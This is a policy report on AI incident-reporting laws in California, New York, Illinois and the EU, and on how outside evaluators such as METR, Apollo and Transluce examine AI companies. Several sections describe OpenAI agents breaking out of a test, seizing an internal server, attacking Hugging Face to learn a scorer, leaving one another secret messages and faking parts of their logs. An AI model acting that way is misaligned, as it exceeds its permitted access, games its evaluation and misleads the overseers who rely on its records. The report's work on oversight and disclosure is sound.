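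## State and European laws on reporting AI incidents

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, although no law clearly required them to. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, New York and Illinois had passed similar ones, and the EU's AI Act also contains a reporting duty. These laws mostly require reports of serious harm that has already happened, and the incidents of 2026 were far less damaging than the harms lawmakers had in mind.

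### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Frontier developers of every size must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so.

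An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to bring out such deception doesn't count.

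As in the law's whistleblower provisions, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would therefore normally not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing just before the bill passed, lists changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident so that some kinds count only if they cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits.

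A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for reports from developers and the public.

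These reports are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The state could learn more about internal-only models from these summaries than from the incident reports, because companies must send the summaries even when nothing has gone wrong.

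### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers.

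The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy the definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had also counted unauthorized use of a frontier model as such an incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The two acts differ from SB 53 mainly in how fast a company must report an incident and what officials can do with the report.

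| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | The same as New York |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Power to share reports with other agencies | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
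| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and starts earlier. A company in California could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident while it was still investigating, whereas in New York the deadline starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The New York office can also write new rules, including ones that require more information after an incident. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the attacks of summer 2026.

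### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the shared definition to the attack soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the attack does not fit any category of incident that requires harm. It could qualify only under the clause on deception, and only if it met all of that clause's conditions.

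Arnold and Llerena found it arguable whether the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to finish the task, without hiding anything. Evidence published in August makes deception easier to establish. According to the local news site Mission Local, METR's review found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

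*It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior.* The agents broke out during a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether they would deceive the company or attack a real business. Arnold and Llerena therefore think this condition was arguably met. The exemption for tests does not cover everything a model does during one.

The hardest condition to meet is that *the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk*. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI capability raise the possible damage, and that an attack that does little damage falls far short of mass injury. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from control, and the attack arguably involved both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of harm on a huge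 scale, which stealing the answers to a test does not prove.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that it owed no report, though this looked weaker after METR described the faked logs. If the attack had to be reported, the 15-day period probably ran from July 20, when OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, to August 4, three weeks before outsiders could read about the logs. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the law, a company's duty to report depends on facts that the report is supposed to reveal.

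A wider definition of a reportable incident would have given early warning only if the deadline was also short. On July 5, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. If the takeover had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, just as the attack was starting. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to stop a test, so even a prompt report might have changed nothing. Still, having to explain the takeover to a regulator might have made OpenAI's managers realize how serious it was.

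### The state's answer and the bill it vetoed

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That aim is sensible, because companies constantly deal with minor security problems and a small state office could not review them all. But a rule could exclude those problems and still cover an attack that about 700 AI agents joined.

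Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the hearing, said that no frontier company's models had met the thresholds when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Because the threshold is so high, a lack of reports could mean that nothing serious has happened or that companies are ignoring the law.

A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models and the companies that develop them. The legislature would have to amend the law to change what counts as an incident.

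Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required safety tests, a way to shut models down and annual outside audits. It would also have set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI attack because the bill had several triggers.

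Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but the final text of SB 1047 supports his claim fairly well. An incident could qualify, even without deception or actual harm, if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested or if technical controls failed critically. Both happened at OpenAI. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

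Eight members of California's congressional delegation had urged Newsom to veto the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued, reasonably, that the federal government is better placed to regulate AI, but there was no federal reporting law when the attack happened.

### The European rules

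The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single death can be enough, and property damage does not have to reach a billion dollars.

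Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code gives a company 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

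It is less clear whether the AI Act covers models used only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. On a strict reading, a company could use a powerful model internally for months and not have to tell the AI Office if the model caused an accident.

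The Act's preamble and the code offer arguments for a broader reading. One passage of the preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. But a preamble can only help interpret the law, and the code is voluntary. Both are easier to apply to a model that eventually goes on sale than to one that never does.

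*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI described only one of the two models behind the attack as unreleased. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack and that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. The AI Office would have a weaker case against a company whose unreleased model had acted alone.

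The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand access to frontier models, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

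OpenAI has not reported incidents to the Commission consistently, perhaps partly because the threshold for reporting is unclear. It sent a report about the German wiki. The day after the Commission confirmed this, Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required the report. Later in September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems" after a software package hosting service. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

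In October the AI Office used its new powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. The AI Office still has an advantage over California's system because it can ask its own questions instead of waiting for a company to decide that an incident qualifies.

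### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

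OpenAI proposed to define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the German wiki incident, since anyone could edit the wiki, or the takeover of OpenAI's own server in early July. Omitting the server takeover would have mattered more, because the takeover gave OpenAI a chance to prevent the later attack.

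Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that monitoring staff and technology would cost smaller developers proportionally more and could create a "moat" around OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb the costs of regulation.

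SB 53's thresholds address much of this objection. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and any company able to train a model with 10²⁶ operations already has a lot of money. The objection would be stronger if the legislature lowered those thresholds. Kimura also accepted that OpenAI's proposal could both give OpenAI an advantage and be necessary for safety.

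Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found OpenAI's description of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. Calvin wrote that policymakers are not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps when OpenAI tells them.

OpenAI made its proposal near the end of California's legislative session. Attorney General Rob Bonta could act sooner, and he announced an investigation into the attack. He could pursue the case even if OpenAI did not have to report the incident, because SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own published safety framework or making misleading statements about its compliance.

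### Federal bills

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule did not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2026 because neither was listed. Every state also requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information. These rules would usually not cover a model that only tried to escape during a test.

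One bill in Congress would require AI companies to tell the government when their models behaved dangerously, for example by trying to escape human control. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators were also considering a "duty of care", which would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm and would let the commerce secretary demand evidence. The reporting bill would inform the government sooner, but a duty of care would give companies a stronger reason to act on what they find. The effect of a duty of care would depend on how officials and courts interpreted "reasonable".

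In December 2026 the United States still had no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. New York's reporting duties were due to begin on January 1, 2027, as were Cal OES's yearly reports on incidents. The Cal OES reports may contain very little if companies share Snow's view of what counts.

### How a reporting law could work better

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that companies report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and civil society, partly so that policymakers could write better-targeted rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, similarly describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It concludes that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Members of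 the study's writing group have since joined Cal OES and Anthropic, so their view is informed but not wholly detached.

If companies report only after serious harm, the state will mostly learn about events that are already in the news. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or show that safeguards failed. AI agents constantly do unexpected things, so this would produce a large number of reports. To keep that manageable, Arnold and Llerena would ask for very little information about a wide range of events and require longer reports only for the worst ones.

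A reporting trigger based on simple facts would also help. For example, a law could require a company to report whenever its model gains unauthorized access to a computer system, whether the company's own or someone else's. Staff could apply that test without deciding whether the model had deceived anyone or how likely a catastrophe was. It would have covered the server takeover and the attack on Hugging Face. The German wiki incident would need a separate rule, perhaps for unintended activity that causes outsiders to lose substantial time or money.

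How much detail a report must include matters as much as what triggers it. OpenAI could have met SB 53's requirements with a few sentences that left out the alert of June 27. Arnold and Llerena list questions a regulator would want answered, including how secure the test environment was, what prompt and incentives the agents had, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how long detection took. OpenAI later answered several of these publicly but did not publish the prompt. A company dealing with an attack may not know the answers within three days, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice and a full report later, with powers for officials to investigate.

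Confidentiality makes detailed reports safer to collect, since they may describe unrepaired software flaws, but it also keeps the reports from people who could learn from them. Arnold and Llerena credit outside researchers, including employees of rival companies, with many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack. Yearly anonymized totals would have given those researchers almost no useful information. A law could keep the full report confidential but require a public summary once the company had fixed the flaws, unless officials found a specific reason to delay it.

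A state agency may also receive information it can't use. Cal OES and its Illinois counterpart can send incident reports to the federal government, but their laws don't give them the same power to send summaries of internal-use risks. Arnold and Llerena find this odd, because those summaries are especially likely to concern national security and the federal government has more of the relevant expertise. New York allows officials to share both. Wider sharing increases the risk of leaks, so the receiving agency should have to protect the information as well as the state does.

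The most difficult problem is to avoid rewarding companies that don't look for risks. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a duty to disclose bad findings can discourage testing. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risks, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The law reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish how they assess such risks and fining those that don't do what they published, but it sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments and regular reports that don't depend on a particular test or release.

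OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would also help, because a company could no longer avoid reporting incidents by failing to watch its agents. Regulators would also need to treat honest mistakes that are promptly reported more leniently than concealed ones, much as aviation regulators do. Otherwise a company with good monitoring could pay more in fines than a careless competitor that never noticed its agents breaking into someone else's computers. Regulators could still punish the carelessness behind an incident if they had evidence of it from another source.

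## Outside evaluators and who decides what they publish

A regulator who receives an incident report usually has only the company's account of what happened, while an outside evaluator can examine the evidence directly. But in 2026 companies decided whether to give evaluators access and what evaluators could see, and often had a say in what evaluators published.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on July 29, 2026, eight days after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

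The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it in their early drafts. METR's freedom to describe the limits of its work probably helped, because a company has a reason to fill gaps it knows the evaluator will otherwise report.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including earlier incidents in training, how the behavior arose, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the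 company investigated. The June 27 alert fell within the agreed dates, but the seven questions did not cover why staff had let the test continue or how OpenAI's managers responded.

OpenAI supplied the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. The three investigators could not read all of this in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and warned that these agents were often unreliable. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The model it used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that had played the main part, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

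The investigation corrected OpenAI's initial claim, made in July, that its models were looking for the answers to a test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. It counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases. OpenAI drew on this work for its own report, published the same day, so outsiders cannot fully tell which of them discovered what.

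OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others. A competitor with enough of OpenAI's raw reasoning could train a model on it, but a hundred short passages are far too few. OpenAI would have had a better case for removing particular passages than for limiting their number. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

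METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admitted in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. It also edited the draft's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Readers can't tell where METR softened its wording, as they can with the redactions it noted.

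In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with sample size and framing problems. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies do not always cut off an evaluator's access after a critical review.

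### Why the companies wanted control

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In private, both companies were asking for significant control over publication. According to Reuters, the companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

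*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account, based on unnamed sources, that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it only wanted to remove secrets, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

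Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators makes some sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread the evidence or accidentally reveal a secret. But without an established reputation, it is also less able to refuse an unreasonable change.

The fear of leaks is also reasonable, because someone who has seen two competitors' plans could accidentally reveal something. But both remedies have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two companies would do little harm if it covered only individuals, but one that covered whole organizations would prevent comparisons such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. By November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently did not insist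 on the broader ban.

### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on October 15. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access "employee-like" and compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

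A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

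| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | None over the report as a whole, but a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |

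The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these terms. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model but cannot include anything it learns about that model in its public report. Outsiders know least about these models, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can, however, tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

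Delays can be justified when a finding would help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Software companies commonly ask the same of people who find flaws in their products, and those people often allow about 90 days. A similar fixed limit for AI evaluations would stop a company from holding back a finding until the model was out of date.

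Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge.

Limits on evaluators' access to employees may matter more than limits on their access to models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore learn of the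 contact before an employee with a warning like those of early 2026 could explain the problem. Few employees are likely to try this after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees.

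Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that researchers at Von Arx's group, Nightingale, thought the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo could explain why a result was inconclusive.

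### What Anthropic redacted

Wide access does not guarantee an informative public report. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

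METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is hard to reconcile with the "narrow" redactions announced three weeks earlier. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

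The same day, METR published a second report, which shows what a public conclusion can leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the Anthropic report that METR reviewed. The public version reported a significant speedup from AI, though less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

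Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader who saw only the public version could not have told whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97. Anthropic could have published its estimate and its doubts without revealing any research method, though rivals would have learned how fast it was moving.

METR noted no comparable loss of evidence in its report on the Hugging Face attack, probably because competitors can learn little about how to build a better model from a transcript of agents misbehaving. The trade-secret objection is much stronger for evidence that AI is speeding up research, because competitors may also learn from it which uses of AI speed up research most.

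### The case for publishing evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra wrote the essay in a personal capacity, a month after the Hugging Face report.

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but Cotra argues that no such rules exist for judging whether humans could lose control of an AI system. She also considers most companies' safety claims too vague to confirm or refute. A model may also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass that kind of test. She therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing new evidence, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its interpretation of the evidence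 for themselves.

The first of three benefits Cotra expects is that companies would learn from one another. Developers need enough detail about a rival's safety method to try it on their own models, and according to Cotra, they learn about each other's work mostly from public documents. System cards and risk reports seldom include that much detail. Companies could in theory share it privately, but Cotra writes that this has "been tried and it's very difficult in practice", for social and legal reasons. The essay gives no examples. The claim fits the record of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have shared jailbreaks but have published little evidence that they exchange detailed safety methods.

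Published evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company staff from faster development, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

Finally, other experts could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated thoroughly or went easy on the company, so a company could hire the friendliest evaluator. METR, for example, criticized the sample size and framing of Anthropic's survey, and readers who know this can decide how much those problems matter.

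Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. The Hugging Face report included a long appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code METR used in its analysis. Since METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, other researchers would need those prompts to repeat the work. METR was partly responsible for this omission, so better redaction rules would not have fixed it.

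### How far the trade-secret objection goes

Reuters reported that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. When it does, no redaction rule will satisfy both companies and evaluators, but a company can still limit how much the public loses. It can publish a range instead of an exact figure, or release the evidence a year later, when it is less useful to rivals.

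*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical method for testing a model when the company will not show its code and the evaluator will not show its test. Each side breaks its code into small pieces, and software checks that the hidden pieces can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, knowing that the company cannot use it to copy the test questions. The test runs in a sealed computing environment once both sides agree, and they decide beforehand who gets the result. A pilot with one of Google's smaller Gemini models fell short of the full design.

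Such a system protects secrets during a test. It would not have helped much in METR's dispute with Anthropic, where the evaluators had already seen the evidence and the disagreement was about what the public could read. It also doesn't suit open-ended investigations, because investigators often don't know what they are looking for until they have read the records.

### Investigating root causes

Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating AI incidents, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would log every case in which an agent clearly violated its developer's or user's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review an investigation of the worst ones. METR's report on four companies earlier in the year documented 44 such cases, so these incidents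 are common enough to need a routine process.

Investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause. For example, they could search the training data for tasks that rewarded similar behavior, or retrain a model without some of that data and see whether the behavior disappeared. They would also assess whether the company's planned remedy addressed the cause.

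| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered its questions |
| Search of the training data | Causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

METR had said that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. But it left the question of causes to OpenAI. No outsider has published a check of whether OpenAI's account of its training is complete or whether its changes to that training will work.

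A full investigation would also be more intrusive, because training data is among the things companies guard most closely. Retraining a large model to test one explanation could be very expensive. Companies could reasonably reserve full investigations for the worst incidents, as long as someone outside the company decides which incidents those are.

### What would make an evaluator independent

Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially or operationally, which is a fair starting point. METR relies on donations, so it comes close to meeting the financial criterion. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the deal that this is not how evaluation should work.

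Nobody in these arrangements meets the operational test. METR used more than $65,000 a day in OpenAI credits and relied on OpenAI to raise its usage limits so that it could get through the transcripts. Companies could instead pay into a common fund. A body they do not control would use the fund to pay for computing and would assign the evaluators, so companies would no longer choose who examines them. Companies would still need a way to reject an individual who was a security risk, but they would have to give reasons that the body could review.

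Requiring companies by law to admit evaluators would do the most to relieve the pressure METR described in its footnote. An evaluator that needs an invitation has to consider whether the company will invite it back, but under such a law a harsh report would not put future access at risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits, and Illinois will require them from 2028. An audit law will achieve less if the company can still pick its auditor and set the questions. OpenAI, for example, agreed to a serious investigation by capable people, but its managers' decisions were out of scope.

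Publication rights matter most when the findings are bad. METR, Apollo and Transluce all secured some version of the right to say that a company removed something important. This right is useful because readers learn to be cautious, but they still can't know what to conclude. Transluce can appeal a redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the dispute stays within OpenAI's organization. A regulator bound by confidentiality rules could receive the full report, rule on disputed redactions, and set a date for publishing passages that are sensitive only because rivals could use them now.

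## Unreleased models and proposals to share capability measurements

Legislators, customers and most researchers know little about models that companies use only internally, so they judge the field by what companies have released. For example, estimates of how far open models trail closed ones mostly compare models that people outside the companies can use. If a company has been using a much stronger model internally for six months, those estimates and any laws based on them are already months out of date when they appear.

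### The models behind the released ones

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described internal models far stronger than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of these models were hard to contain or control even during internal tests.

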